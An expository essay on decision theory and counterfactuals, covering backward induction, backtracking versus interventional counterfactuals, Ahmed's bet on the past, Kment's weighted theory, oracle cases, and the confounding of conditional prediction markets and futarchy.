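Aumann evaluates the plan using what Bob actually knows. Bob knows that Ann would continue at her second move, so stopping would get him 1 instead of 3. His plan is therefore irrational, so the players don't have common knowledge of rationality and the example doesn't contradict the theorem.

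Stalnaker asks what would be rational for Bob if he did get to move. He would have just seen Ann do something he was certain she wouldn't do, so he might no longer be sure that she would continue at her second move. If she stopped there, he would get 0, so he has some reason to stop first and take 1. On this view, his plan to stop is rational. Both players are rational and this is common knowledge, yet they end up with 2 each.

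The standard of rationality in this example is weak. Bob's plan counts as rational if, for each alternative, he can't rule out a possibility in which the plan does at least as well. If he maximised expected value, he would stop only if he thought the chance that Ann would give up 3 for 0 was above 2/3. For him to think that, her first move would have to change his opinion of her a great deal.

Halpern (2003), in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, showed that Aumann's and Stalnaker's results are both correct, because the two interpret "if Bob were to move" differently. Halpern also adds a condition to Stalnaker's model. As Pacuit and Roy explain it, Bob must already consider possible anything that he would consider possible about the rest of the game after the surprise. Bob is now certain that Ann would continue at her second move, so under this condition he would remain certain,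 and his plan to stop would be irrational. With this condition, common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome even on Stalnaker's interpretation. Aumann's theorem is the special case in which Bob's beliefs about the rest of the game don't change.

Stalnaker allows Ann's unexpected first move to count as evidence about her second, but Aumann doesn't. In *Belief revision in games*, Stalnaker (1998) says that the rationality of a choice depends both on what players believe now and on how they would revise their beliefs after a surprise.

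In some games it is hard to defend leaving those beliefs unchanged. Pacuit and Roy give another game with the same order of moves, in which stopping pays Ann and Bob (2, 1) at the first move, (1, 6) at the second and (7, 5) at the third, and continuing to the end pays (6, 6). Under backward induction, Ann stops at once. If she continues, Bob has to conclude either that she made a mistake or that she doesn't have the beliefs about him that common knowledge of rationality requires. *Grappling With the Centipede* (1998) describes the standard objection that backward induction requires players to remain confident in each other's future rationality even at points they could reach only through irrational play.

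Pacuit and Roy report that the dominant view now uses *strong belief*, which a player keeps until she learns something that contradicts it. In the first game, if Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational, he can still explain why she continued. She gave up a certain 2, which is reasonable if she hopes to get 3, and she can get 3 only by continuing again at her second move. Her surprising move is evidence that she will continue again, so Bob should continue too.

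## The firing squad and the bet on the past

In the last game, Bob's best move depended on how he explained a move he hadn't expected. Supposing that a past event had gone differently raises a similar problem, because the event's causes may have to change too. Pearl's example is a firing squad. A court orders an execution, a captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. If rifleman A had not fired, would the prisoner have lived?

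Both answers are defensible, as von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2023), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, show with a model of four equations:

- The captain signals if and only if the court orders the execution.
- Rifleman A fires if and only if the captain signals.
- Rifleman B fires if and only if the captain signals.
- The prisoner dies if and only if at least one rifleman fires.

An intervention follows Pearl's three steps.

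1. Everyone fired, so the court gave the order.
2. Replace A's equation with "A does not fire", and leave the other three alone.
3. Recompute. The captain signals, B fires, and the prisoner dies.

A backtracking counterfactual keeps all four equations.

1. Find the histories that the equations allow. There are only two. Either the court gives the order and everything else follows, or it gives no order and nobody fires.
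2. Rule out the history in which A fires. In the one that remains, the court gave no order.
3. Recompute from there. B holds his fire too, and the prisoner lives.

Intervening cuts the link between the captain and A, as if A had disobeyed or his rifle had jammed, while backtracking keeps the link and supposes that the captain gave no order. The right choice depends on why someone is asking. If A wants to know whether his shot made a difference, he should reason by intervention, and he will find that the prisoner would have died anyway. Backtracking suits the prisoner's brother, if he was waiting outside and listening for A's rifle to learn what the court had decided. He could truly say that if A hadn't fired, the court would have granted a reprieve.

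### Choosing among altered pasts

The squad's equations allow only one past in which A doesn't fire, but most models allow many pasts for a given counterfactual. In an example from von Kügelgen and colleagues, X equals its background condition, Y equals X plus a second background condition, and Z equals X + Y plus a third. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background conditions are 1, 1 and −1. We then want to know what Z would have been if Y had been 3.

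An intervention on Y leaves X at 1, so Z would have been 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Under backtracking, something earlier must have made Y higher. If Y's own background condition had been higher by 1, Z would again have been 3. If X had been higher by 1, Z would have been 4, because X also affects Z directly. If each had been higher by a half, Z would have been 3.5.

To choose among these pasts, von Kügelgen and colleagues introduce a *backtracking conditional*, P_B(u′ | u), which gives the probability of each set of altered background conditions u′ when the actual conditions are u. The calculation again has three steps.

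1. Weight each pair of actual and altered conditions by P(u) × P_B(u′ | u). Keep only the pairs in which u produces what we observed and u′ produces what we are supposing, and rescale their weights to sum to 1.
2. Add up the weights over u, which leaves a probability for each u′.
3. Run the unchanged equations forward from each u′ to the outcome.

In the example, if the conditional treats equal changes to the two background conditions as equally likely, the most probable explanation splits the change evenly between them, and Z is 3.5. If it treats X's condition as much harder to change, Z moves towards 3, its value under intervention.

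Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that a good conditional should give no change the highest probability and treat the actual and altered worlds symmetrically. They also allow an extreme choice that ignores what actually happened and gives u′ its ordinary probability. Backtracking then reduces to conditioning on the supposed event, so EDT's conditional reading is a special case of backtracking.

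Lucas and Kemp had earlier proposed a simple rule between the extremes. Each background condition keeps its actual value with probability s, and otherwise we draw it again from its usual distribution. To apply this to the squad, we add a chance that a rifle jams. Suppose s is 0.9, each rifle jams once in a hundred times, and courts withhold the order half the time. In the altered world, the order is missing with probability 0.05, and A's rifle jams with probability 0.001. If A didn't fire, a missing order is a far more likely explanation than a jam, and the prisoner lives with probability 0.98. If courts withheld the order only once in a hundred times, the two explanations would be about equally likely, and the prisoner's chance of living would fall to about one-half.

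Backtracking also can't distinguish a model in which X causes Y from one in which Y causes X, or from one in which a background condition causes both, if all three produce the same values from the same background conditions. This matters for decisions. Backtracking from a barometer's reading, for example, wouldn't reveal that moving the needle by hand won't change the weather. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore offer backtracking as a supplement to intervention, mainly for diagnosis and explanation. They also sketch a way to combine the two by giving each variable a switch that indicates whether its usual equation applies or something outside the model has set it.

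### Going back only as far as necessary

A fast bus stops suddenly, making Tom fall and injure Jerry. Would Jerry have been hurt if Tom had not fallen? Under an intervention, Tom stays standing while the bus brakes hard, which may be physically impossible and has probably never occurred in any data. The data therefore lack overlap, and a statistical model's prediction of what would happen next is a guess.

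Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking*, would instead imagine the bus slowing down gradually. Their method looks for the smallest change to the causes of the supposed event that keeps the whole scenario realistic:

minimise the distance between the actual and altered values of the event's causes, subject to naturalness > ε

Here ε is a small constant. A scenario's naturalness is that of its least natural part, and each part's naturalness is measured by how common its value is given its direct causes. After finding the smallest sufficient change, the method intervenes on the event and on whatever else had to change, then calculates the consequences as Pearl would.

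The answer depends on the threshold ε, which the analyst picks. Suppose A ignores a signal once in a thousand times, the captain ignores an order once in fifty, and ε is 0.01. A's refusal alone is then too unusual, but the captain's silence is common enough, so the change stops with him. The court still gives its order, neither rifleman fires, and the prisoner lives. The full backtracking procedure would have gone back to the court. If ε were 0.0001, A's refusal would be natural enough on its own, so B would still fire and the prisoner would die.

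Hao and colleagues don't claim that their reading is the only correct one, and they recommend it where data have to support the answer. It is less suitable for someone making a choice. A passenger deciding whether to hold the rail gains nothing from imagining a gentler driver, because she doesn't control the brakes.

### Lewis's small miracle

If the world is deterministic, its state at one time and the laws of nature determine everything that happens. Something could have gone differently only if an earlier state had been different or a law had failed. Lewis preferred the second option. He held that a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the possible worlds closest to ours where its antecedent is true. In those worlds, history matches ours exactly until shortly before the supposed event. A small, local violation of our laws, which he called a *miracle*, then brings the event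 about, and afterwards the laws hold again.

*Causal Decision Theory is false* illustrates this with Richard Nixon not pressing a button on his washing machine. In the closest worlds where he does press it, his life is the same up to that point, but then one extra neuron fires in his brain. He presses the button, the machine runs as usual, and his clothes are clean an hour later.

Lewis thought it better to allow a small miracle, one misfiring neuron, than to give up a past that matches ours perfectly. If two worlds obey the same deterministic laws and are ever in the same state, they have the same history throughout. So if Nixon presses the button in a world that obeys our laws, that world must have differed from ours at every earlier time, even before there were people. Cian Dorr and others accept this consequence. They keep the laws and say that the distant past would have been slightly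 different, perhaps only microscopically. Pearl doesn't speak of miracles, but he replaces an equation, which has the same effect.

How close a world is depends on more than how well its past matches ours. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment discusses a lottery in which you turn down ticket 17, which then wins in a random draw. It seems true that if you had bought the ticket, you would have won, although the draw came later and could have gone differently. But it seems false that 17 would still have won if the company had used another machine. We hold the result fixed in the first case because buying a ticket doesn't affect the draw, and we let it vary in the second because the choice of machine does.

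### When people backtrack

Psychologists have found that people use both readings. In the experiments that von Kügelgen and colleagues review, the wording of the question makes a large difference to which reading people use. Gerstenberg and colleagues (2013) found that participants were more likely to backtrack when the question explicitly asked about the causes of the supposed event. When it asked directly about the effects, most didn't backtrack. Someone weighing an act normally asks about its effects, so this agrees with Hagmayer and Sloman's finding that people treat their own choices as interventions.

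Rips and Edwards (2013) propose that people first work out how the supposed event most likely came about. They use the context, the exact wording and how reliably the mechanism works, and they backtrack if the most likely explanation involves an earlier event. On this account, people who have heard that the riflemen never disobey and that courts often grant reprieves should be more willing to conclude that the prisoner would have lived.

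Han and colleagues (2014) suggest that people backtrack if and only if doing so makes the counterfactual claim true. If so, the same person could agree on one occasion that the prisoner would have lived and on another that he would have died anyway. Her agreement with either claim would then be weak evidence of how she would reason without a suggested answer.

Historians may backtrack more consistently. The philosopher Julian Reiss argues that when they ask what would have happened if a leader had decided differently, they look for earlier conditions that were likely at the time and could have led to the different decision, rather than supposing that a miracle produced it.

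### Ahmed's bet on the past

In decision theory, which act is rational can depend on whether we evaluate counterfactuals by changing the past or by breaking a law. The philosopher Arif Ahmed showed this with a bet in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Billie has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition P written on it, and Suzie must take one of two bets that P is true. Bet 1 risks $1 to win $10, and Bet 2 risks $10 to win $1.

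| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Before Suzie chooses, Billie tells her that P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now. Suzie believes that she is free to take either bet, and that the past and the laws of nature have already settled which one she will take.

In a more careful version, P doesn't refer to a bet on itself. Suzie raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, guarantees that she lowers her hand. Whether P is true therefore depends on the state of the world on a date she can't influence.

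If p is the probability that P is true, and neither bet changes it, then

U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is, and CDT recommends it. But Suzie can't win Bet 1. If she takes it, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2 and determinism is true, the past did cause her to take it, and she wins $1.

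Determinism affects only the result of Bet 2. If nothing had settled her choice in advance, P would be false whichever bet she took, and Bet 2 would lose $10. Let δ be the probability that the past settled her choice, given that she takes Bet 2. Jeffrey's formula gives 11δ − 10 for Bet 2 and −1 for Bet 1, so EDT recommends Bet 2 only if δ is above 9/11 (about 82%). In the original story, Suzie is certain of determinism, so δ is 1.

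The case resembles Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty can say that one-boxing would have left her with nothing. Suzie, after losing $1 on Bet 1, can similarly say that Bet 2 would have lost her $10, because P is false. But Newcomb's predictor could have made a mistake without any law of nature failing, whereas under determinism Suzie could lose Bet 2 only if a law failed.

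Ahmed concludes that Suzie should take Bet 2. He thinks she should see herself as choosing between worlds that have differed all along. A causal theorist who disagrees has to say what she should hold fixed. She can't affect the past or the laws. But *Decision-making under determinism* points out that she can't hold both fixed and still suppose that she acts differently, because together they settle what she does.

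### Taking the bet that loses

A causal theorist can accept that Suzie should take Bet 1. Kment reports James Joyce's defence of this answer for a version of the case in which she is highly confident, but not certain, that the laws are deterministic. If they are, only one bet is compatible with the past and the laws. Joyce says that she then isn't really making a choice, so she should deliberate as if the laws are not deterministic. On that assumption, the past leaves both bets open, so her choice can't be evidence about it, and Bet 1 is better by $9.

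The interventionist argued similarly in the smoking case that the norms of choice don't apply if the lesion affects what the agent does. Kment doubts that Suzie lacks a real choice, since the past might determine what she does *by* determining that she will deliberate and decide. He also describes a bet on determinism in which Joyce's reasoning does badly.

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
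|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | wins $1,000,000 | wins nothing |
| Bet against it | loses $1,000,000 | wins $1 |

If an agent is 99% sure of determinism whichever bet she takes, betting on it is worth $990,000 on average, and betting against it loses nearly as much. By Joyce's reasoning, she should consider only the right-hand column and so bet against determinism for the sake of $1. The argument for Bet 1 therefore can't rest on ignoring the deterministic possibilities.

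Suzie could instead appeal directly to dominance, which doesn't require her to ignore anything. She would then have to explain why it matters that Bet 1 pays more if she takes it and P is true, since she is certain that this won't happen.

### Holding the laws fixed

Ahmed's second example makes it harder to keep the past fixed and let the laws vary. In it, you are almost certain that a deterministic theory L is true. You can affirm or deny L, and you only want to say something true.

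Suppose that L is true and you affirm it. If you had denied it, with the same past, a law would have failed, so L would have been false and your denial true. Now suppose that L is true and you deny it. If you had affirmed it, with the same past, L would again have been false, and so would your affirmation. In both cases, denying L does as well as affirming it. If L is false, denying it can only do better. So CDT with a fixed past never favours affirming L, however strong your evidence for it.

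Dorr's account of counterfactuals removes both problems. If Suzie had chosen differently, the laws would still have held and the remote past would have been slightly different. P would have changed with her choice, so she should take Bet 2. You should also affirm L, since it stays true whatever you say. According to *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Dorr makes a strong case for this view of the past, but Ahmed objects to basing a decision theory on non-causal dependence. A defender of Dorr could reply that the differences in the past would usually be microscopic and wouldn't change what a predictor put in a box yesterday, so CDT could still recommend two-boxing in many versions of Newcomb's problem.

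But Kment shows that the same problem arises again if Billie rewrites his slip of paper. The slip now specifies the past state of the world directly, by listing every particle, and the new proposition is that this state, together with whatever the laws are, guarantees that Suzie takes Bet 2. The payoffs are the same as before. On Dorr's account, if she had chosen differently, the laws would have been the same, and the proposition would still have been about the state listed on the slip. Its truth therefore doesn't depend on her choice, so Bet 1 is again better by $9, although it is certain to lose.

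*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2022) argues that causal theorists can't have two recommendations they want, which are to affirm a well-supported deterministic theory and to two-box in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws. The argument applies to any theory that evaluates an act by supposing it done and averaging over what follows. Suppose the laws guarantee a correct prediction. If we hold them fixed when we imagine a one-boxer taking both boxes, the prediction has to change, and the opaque box is empty. If we hold the contents of the box fixed instead, a law has to fail.

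Williamson and Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, think that causal theorists can bet sensibly on laws if they make a fairly conservative change, which ties the truth of certain counterfactuals to facts about the actual world. According to Kment, one of their proposals uses impossible worlds. In the closest world where you deny L, the past is the same and L is still true, even though the past and L together rule out your denying it. Your denial is then false, as it should be. But this doesn't help Suzie, because if the past and the laws are both unchanged, so is P, and CDT recommends Bet 1. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, treats the same conflict as a general puzzle about determinism and counterfactuals, which affects decision theory because CDT relies on counterfactuals.

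### Ruling out what can't happen

A more direct response is to remove the impossible combinations from Suzie's table. Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson proposed a rule of this kind in 2020. If an agent is certain that an act could lead to an outcome only by breaking the actual laws, she should ignore that outcome when she evaluates the act and rescale the probabilities of the remaining outcomes. Under this rule, Suzie ignores the outcomes in which she wins Bet 1 or loses Bet 2. Bet 1 is then worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1, so she takes Bet 2.

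Kment objects that the rule removes outcomes when it should remove states of the world. In his version of the example, someone also tossed a coin yesterday that had a 60% chance of landing tails. Each bet now pays $1 if it wins and nothing if it loses.

- Raising your hand wins if P is true *or* the coin landed heads.
- Lowering your hand wins if P is true *and* the coin landed tails.

You are certain of determinism, so if you raise your hand, P is false and you win only if the coin lands heads, which has probability 0.4. If you lower it, P is true and you win if the coin lands tails, which has probability 0.6, so you should lower it. But either act could win or lose without breaking a law, depending on the coin, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule removes nothing. The causal calculation then gives raising your hand a value of 0.6p + 0.4 and lowering it a value of 0.6p, so it recommends raising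 it.

### Kment's weighted average

Kment's own theory removes states. He starts from the idea that an agent should accept whatever her decision doesn't affect. If there is no backwards causation, that includes the past and the laws, and imagining them otherwise is wishful thinking. An agent who knew all the unaffected facts could work out what each act would bring, unless those facts ruled the act out, in which case it would have no value for her to estimate. Kment concludes that a real agent, who lacks this information, should evaluate each act on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it.

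Write "settled" for the case in which the unaffected facts determine whether the agent does A, and "open" for the case in which they don't. Kment proves that the value of A is then

P(settled | A is allowed) × V(A | settled) + P(open | A is allowed) × U(A | open)

V is the evidential value and U is the causal value. An agent who is certain her choice is settled should therefore follow EDT, and one who is certain it is open should follow CDT.

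Suppose that Suzie is 95% sure that her choice is settled, and thinks each bet equally likely, whether her choice is settled or open. When she evaluates Bet 2, she sets aside the 47.5% probability that the unaffected facts rule it out. The remaining 52.5% consists of a 47.5% probability that those facts guarantee Bet 2, which then wins $1, and a 5% probability that her choice is open, in which case P is false and Bet 2 loses $10. Dividing each by 52.5% gives probabilities of about 0.905 and 0.095, so the value of Bet 2 is 0.905 × 1 − 0.095 × 10, or about −$0.05. Bet 1 is worse, because it loses $1 in every case that allows it.

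| | Bet 1 | Bet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | −$1.00 | $0.45 |
| CDT | $4.23 | −$4.78 |
| Kment | −$1.00 | −$0.05 |

Kment agrees with EDT about which bet to take here, but gives Bet 2 a lower value than EDT does. CDT gives Bet 1 a value of $4.23, although Suzie is certain that it will lose.

In Newcomb's problem, Kment's theory recommends one-boxing if the choice is settled and two-boxing if it is open. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate either way and the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. One-boxing is then better by $979,000 if the choice is settled, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 if it is open. An agent who starts out equally likely to choose either should therefore take one box if she thinks there is more than about a 0.2% chance that her choice is settled. Few people could rule out determinism that firmly. Kment says Newcomb's problem supports CDT, but on these figures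 his own theory recommends one-boxing to nearly everyone.

The theory's values also jump sharply. An agent who is certain that the past gives her eventual choice a chance of 0.9999 should value one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. If she becomes certain that the chance was 1, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the jump follows from evaluating each act on the assumption that it is allowed. At 0.9999 both acts are allowed, so she learns nothing about the box from this assumption. At 1, only the act she will perform is allowed, so assuming that an act is allowed is as informative as assuming that she performs it. This explains the jump, but it may not reassure someone who thinks that so small a difference in chance shouldn't matter.

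Kment accepts a stranger result about betting on laws. Exactly one of three messages is true, and you know their probabilities:

| Message | Probability |
|---|---|
| L is true, and you are bound to deny it | 0.6 |
| L is true, and you are bound to affirm it | 0.1 |
| L is false, and your choice is open, with a 1/7 chance that you affirm L | 0.3 |

To evaluate affirming L, you set aside the first message. The other two have probabilities in the ratio 1 to 3, so affirming L has a 1/4 chance of being right. To evaluate denying L, you set aside the second message, and denying L has a 1/3 chance of being right. You should therefore deny L, although you are 70% sure it is true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection. But the same figures imply that people who affirm L are right 70% of the time and people who deny it only 30%. Anyone who thinks Suzie should take Bet 2 because the people who take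 it win will find this advice hard to accept.

### News from an oracle

Suzie knows that the past agrees with her choice, whatever she chooses. *Decision and Foreknowledge* (Gallow 2021) instead considers an oracle who learns about later events from the events themselves, as a time traveller might. Gallow argues that her foreknowledge creates no new problems for CDT, and that people's intuitions about such cases often confuse control over what they believe with control over what happens. As a check, he recommends looking at the choice as a better-informed bystander would.

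In one of his examples, Santa has left you and your sister a gift each, one containing a toy and the other a lump of coal. You are about to put a reindeer sticker on one of them, and the oracle tells you the sticker will go on the gift with the toy. Hitchcock would first suppose that you place the sticker by an intervention, and then take the oracle's news into account. On his method, you should put the sticker on your own gift if you want the toy. Gallow says it makes no difference where you put it, because Santa has already packed the gifts.

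He supports this by imagining that your sister has the sticker instead. She would pay $100 for you to have the toy, and putting the sticker on your gift costs $90. You have looked inside your gift and seen the toy, so from your perspective she would be wasting her money. The same would be true if you had seen coal.

The oracle case does show a fault in one version of CDT. For $50, you can buy a ticket that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and the oracle tells you that it will land tails. If we weight the outcomes by their objective chances, as Lewis does, and the chance of heads is still one-half, the ticket has an expected profit of $25 and you should buy it. Gallow instead holds the result of the toss fixed, because buying the ticket doesn't affect it, so the ticket loses $50. Kment treats the lottery draw in the same way.

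Knowing that something will happen is also different from knowing that it will happen whatever you do. A poor man must go into battle, where he has a 90% chance of surviving in armour and a 10% chance without it. Armour would cost him his savings, which he values a tenth as much as his life. The oracle tells him that he will survive. He may still need armour, because if he is going to buy it, it is probably why he survives.

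Gallow calculates that CDT recommends buying the armour if the man already thinks he is more than 20% likely to buy it, and keeping his savings if he thinks it less likely. Gallow doesn't like this dependence on what the man expects to do, but argues that CDT has the same weakness in cases without an oracle. He thinks the man should buy the armour whatever he expects.

Gallow and Stern disagree about a case in which an oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken. Smoking causes cancer by blackening the lungs, and hardly anything else blackens them. Stern keeps this prediction fixed while he considers each act, and concludes that you may as well enjoy smoking. Gallow replies that if you find yourself deciding not to smoke, you have evidence that the oracle was wrong or that you misremember what she said.

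Gallow presses the point with a choice between $1 and $100, in which the oracle says you will take the $1. If you hold her prophecy fixed, you can't evaluate taking the $100, because you are already assuming that you won't take it. Gallow says you should take the $100 anyway and conclude that the prophecy was false or that you have misremembered it.

Suzie can't answer Billie in this way, because P isn't anyone's report and so no prophet could have been mistaken. She can doubt only determinism. Gallow's bystander doesn't settle her case either. If he knew that the state of the world in 10 million BC made P true, he would see that Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2. But if he also knew the laws, he could work out that she would take Bet 2, and that she could take Bet 1 only if the past had been different or a law had failed. When he looks into the gifts, by contrast, he can imagine the sticker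 on either one without changing anything he sees inside.

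## Markets that bet on the results of a decision

Gallow's bystander knows more than the person who is choosing. A company's board could get advice from many such bystanders by letting them bet. Suppose the board is considering firing the chief executive. An exchange sells two contracts, each of which pays the company's share price a year from now. Trades in the first count only if the board fires her, and trades in the second only if it keeps her. After the decision, the exchange refunds the trades that don't count. If the first contract costs $105 and the second $95, the board seems to have a good reason to fire her.

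A market is *conditional* if the exchange refunds all bets unless a given event occurs. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, gives the example of a bet that carbon emissions will rise, which counts only if a climate treaty becomes law. Suppose that a contract pays $1 if they rise. A trader who buys it at price x expects to gain

P(treaty) × [P(emissions rise | treaty) − x]

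A trader should buy if the price x is below P(emissions rise | treaty) and sell if it is above, however likely the treaty is. The price should therefore settle at that conditional probability. This assumes, for simplicity, that traders care only about their average winnings and that nobody is rich or reckless enough to distort the price.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that people could make decisions by comparing such prices. In his 2002 talk *Conditional Markets*, he suggested comparing expected war deaths with and without moving American troops, and national income under different presidents. He later told the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2014) that for about $1 million he could set up markets on the share prices of large American companies, conditional on whether their chief executives left. He calls government by this method *futarchy*. Under futarchy, voters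 decide what counts as success, and the government adopts the policies with the better prices.

### Common causes in the price

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) shows how these prices can mislead, using an imaginary version of the 2016 American election. Voters fear a nuclear attack by North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, and want to know whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make one more likely. The election result does not affect the risk of an attack, but rebels may overthrow Kim, and whether they succeed affects both the result and the risk. The world is in one of seven equally likely states.

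| Kim | Winner | Number of states | States with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| survives | Clinton | 2 | 1 |
| survives | Bush | 2 | 1 |
| is overthrown | Clinton | 1 | 0 |
| is overthrown | Bush | 2 | 0 |

Changing the winner in any state of the world would not change whether an attack occurs, so the probability of an attack is 2/7 under both do(Clinton wins) and do(Bush wins). But an attack occurs in one of the three states where Clinton wins and one of the four where Bush wins, so the conditional prices are 1/3 and 1/4. Voters who compare these prices will choose Bush to reduce a risk that the election doesn't affect.

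Every trader in this story knows the whole table, but they still can't afford to price both contracts at 2/7, because anyone who sold the Clinton contract at that price would lose money on average. This is true even of a trader who follows CDT in her own life, because she doesn't choose the president and the exchange pays her according to what happens when Clinton wins. philh (2024) points out in *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* that such a market is about what happens in worlds where an event occurs, which may differ from what would happen if you caused the event.

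The same thing can go wrong for the board. Dynomight imagines a billionaire who has just bought the company and is rumoured to hate its chief executive so much that he would ruin the company to spite her. Suppose the rumour is true with probability 0.1. If it is true, she is fired with probability 0.9, and each share loses $50 whether or not she is fired. If it is false, she is fired with probability 0.1. Apart from the $50 loss, a share is worth $100 if she stays and $105 if she is fired, because she is a poor manager.

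Half of all firings then come from spite, so the contract that counts if she is fired is worth 105 − 25 = $80. The other contract is worth about $99, because keeping her is good evidence that the rumour is false. Keeping her therefore looks better by $19, even though firing her would add $5 to the share price. The exchange here uses the share price a year later, so the fall in price can't have caused the firing, but the billionaire's influence still distorts the comparison.

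If traders know what the common cause is, they can run separate markets for each of its values. The chance of an attack is 1/2 under either winner if Kim survives, and zero if rebels overthrow him. Weighting these by 4/7 and 3/7, the probabilities of survival and overthrow, gives the correct answer, 2/7. But ten yes-or-no common causes would need 1,024 markets for each candidate, and the exchange would refund the bets in nearly all of them. Anders_H adds that traders may disagree about which causes to include.

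### Letting the prices decide

Anders_H thought he had a complete solution, at least in theory. The voters promise in advance that the prices alone will determine who becomes president. Kim's survival can then no longer influence the election, except through what traders know about it:

outcome ← traders' information → final prices → decision

The final prices screen off the decision from the traders' information, so someone who has seen those prices learns nothing more about that information from the decision. A trader who bids earlier hasn't seen the final prices, so for her the decision is still evidence about what other traders will find out.

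In 2025, Dynomight illustrated this problem with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or never does, and there is a 59% chance that it always does. A contract on each coin pays $1 if that coin lands heads. When trading ends, the exchange flips the coin whose contract has the higher price and refunds all bets on the other one.

A trader who has to guess now should prefer that the exchange flip A. But suppose she expects other traders to discover, before trading ends, whether B always or never lands heads. If it always does, they will bid the price of a B contract up towards $1, the exchange will flip B, and her contract will pay $1. If it never does, the price will collapse, the exchange won't flip B, and she will get her money back. Buying a B contract at any price below $1 is therefore profitable on average. An A contract is worth only 60 cents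 to her, because if the exchange flips A, it has a 60% chance of landing heads.

The price of B badly overstates its chance of landing heads, but following the market is still a good idea. With probability 0.59 the exchange flips a coin that is certain to land heads, and otherwise it flips A:

0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.6 = 0.836

Choosing A at the start would give only 0.6. The early price of B roughly matches what happens when the exchange flips B, because the exchange flips B only if B has turned out to be good. That price is the wrong estimate of what would happen if someone flipped B now.

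Bolton Bailey, a user of the betting site Manifold, turned this example into a real market and announced that he would reveal B's type 24 hours before trading ended. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* (2025), a post from the site's newsletter, traders soon bid B up to about 90%. Another user opened more markets on the two prices to try to correct them, but the gap remained. Dynomight had predicted the result and counted it as a success, but acknowledged that the prices were accurate by the time the market closed.

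If people weren't sure the final choice would be right, one would expect a price of 90 cents instead of $1. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* allows for a small chance that the exchange flips B even though B never lands heads, or flips A even though B always lands heads. If each mistake has probability 0.1, the probability that B always lands heads and the exchange flips it is 0.531, and the probability that B never lands heads and the exchange flips it is 0.041. A contract on B is therefore worth 0.531 / (0.531 + 0.041), or about 93 cents.

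The newsletter also reports a more favourable test. A user called Tumbles played rock-paper-scissors against the traders. Before each round, he secretly chose his move and sent it to a third person. For each of the three moves, the traders then bet on whether they would win the match if they played it, and they played the move with the highest price. Tumbles could also bet, except in the last 12 hours of a round, so he could try to mislead them. The traders won 4–3. Players choosing at random would win half of such matches, so this result is very weak evidence that the method works.

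### Why no payout rule can fix the price

Dynomight proved that, under certain assumptions, the exchange can't make traders reveal what they expect by changing how it pays them. Suppose a trader pays x for a contract on one coin, and the contract's final price is y. Let z be 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The exchange pays her f(x, y, z), where f can be any rule that gives her exactly x back if y is below some threshold c. Under those assumptions, no such rule makes every trader bid the probability she gives to the coin landing heads if someone flipped it regardless of its final price.

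The proof compares two traders who disagree only about cases in which they would get refunds. Suppose both think the final price has a one-half chance of reaching c, and that if it does, the coin lands heads with probability 0.8. They also agree on how likely each final price above c is and on the probability of heads at each of those prices. For cases where the price doesn't reach c, the first trader thinks the coin would have landed heads with probability 0.5, and the second thinks 0.1.

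| | First trader | Second trader |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, if the price reaches c | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Heads, if it doesn't | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Heads overall | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Both expect the same payout from any given bid, because they agree about every case in which the exchange does more than return their money. The same bids are therefore best for both, so no rule can lead each to bid her true expectation, which is 0.65 for the first and 0.45 for the second.

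Dynomight's first version of the proof assumed only that the traders agreed about the average outcome above the threshold. A reader, Baram Sosis, pointed out that this isn't enough, because a payout rule could also respond to other differences between their beliefs, and Dynomight corrected the proof.

The theorem is about the accuracy of a price and doesn't imply that people who compare prices will choose badly. It also assumes that traders are uncertain about the final price. Dynomight accepts that a trader who knows she is making the last bid has a reason to bid honestly, because she no longer learns anything from whether the market goes ahead. But if all traders waited until the last moment, earlier prices would poorly reflect what they knew.

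### Whether the bias lasts until the decision

Hanson accepts that the coin prices are biased and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He denies that this is a serious objection to futarchy. He calls the problem *decision selection bias* and says that it requires three things to happen in order:

1. Traders set a price.
2. New information arrives.
3. Someone uses that information to make the decision.

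In the election example, traders bet first, then Kim survives or doesn't, and then the voters choose. If the traders bet after learning that Kim had survived, both prices would be 1/2. Hanson therefore recommends announcing the decision time clearly and using the prices from just before it. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also recommends letting people with inside information trade, so that the prices reflect whatever the decision maker knows. A board that privately knows about the billionaire's plans would then have to trade on them or publish them. *Issues In Information Market Design* likewise attributes the danger to traders' suspicion that decision makers will know more than the traders do.

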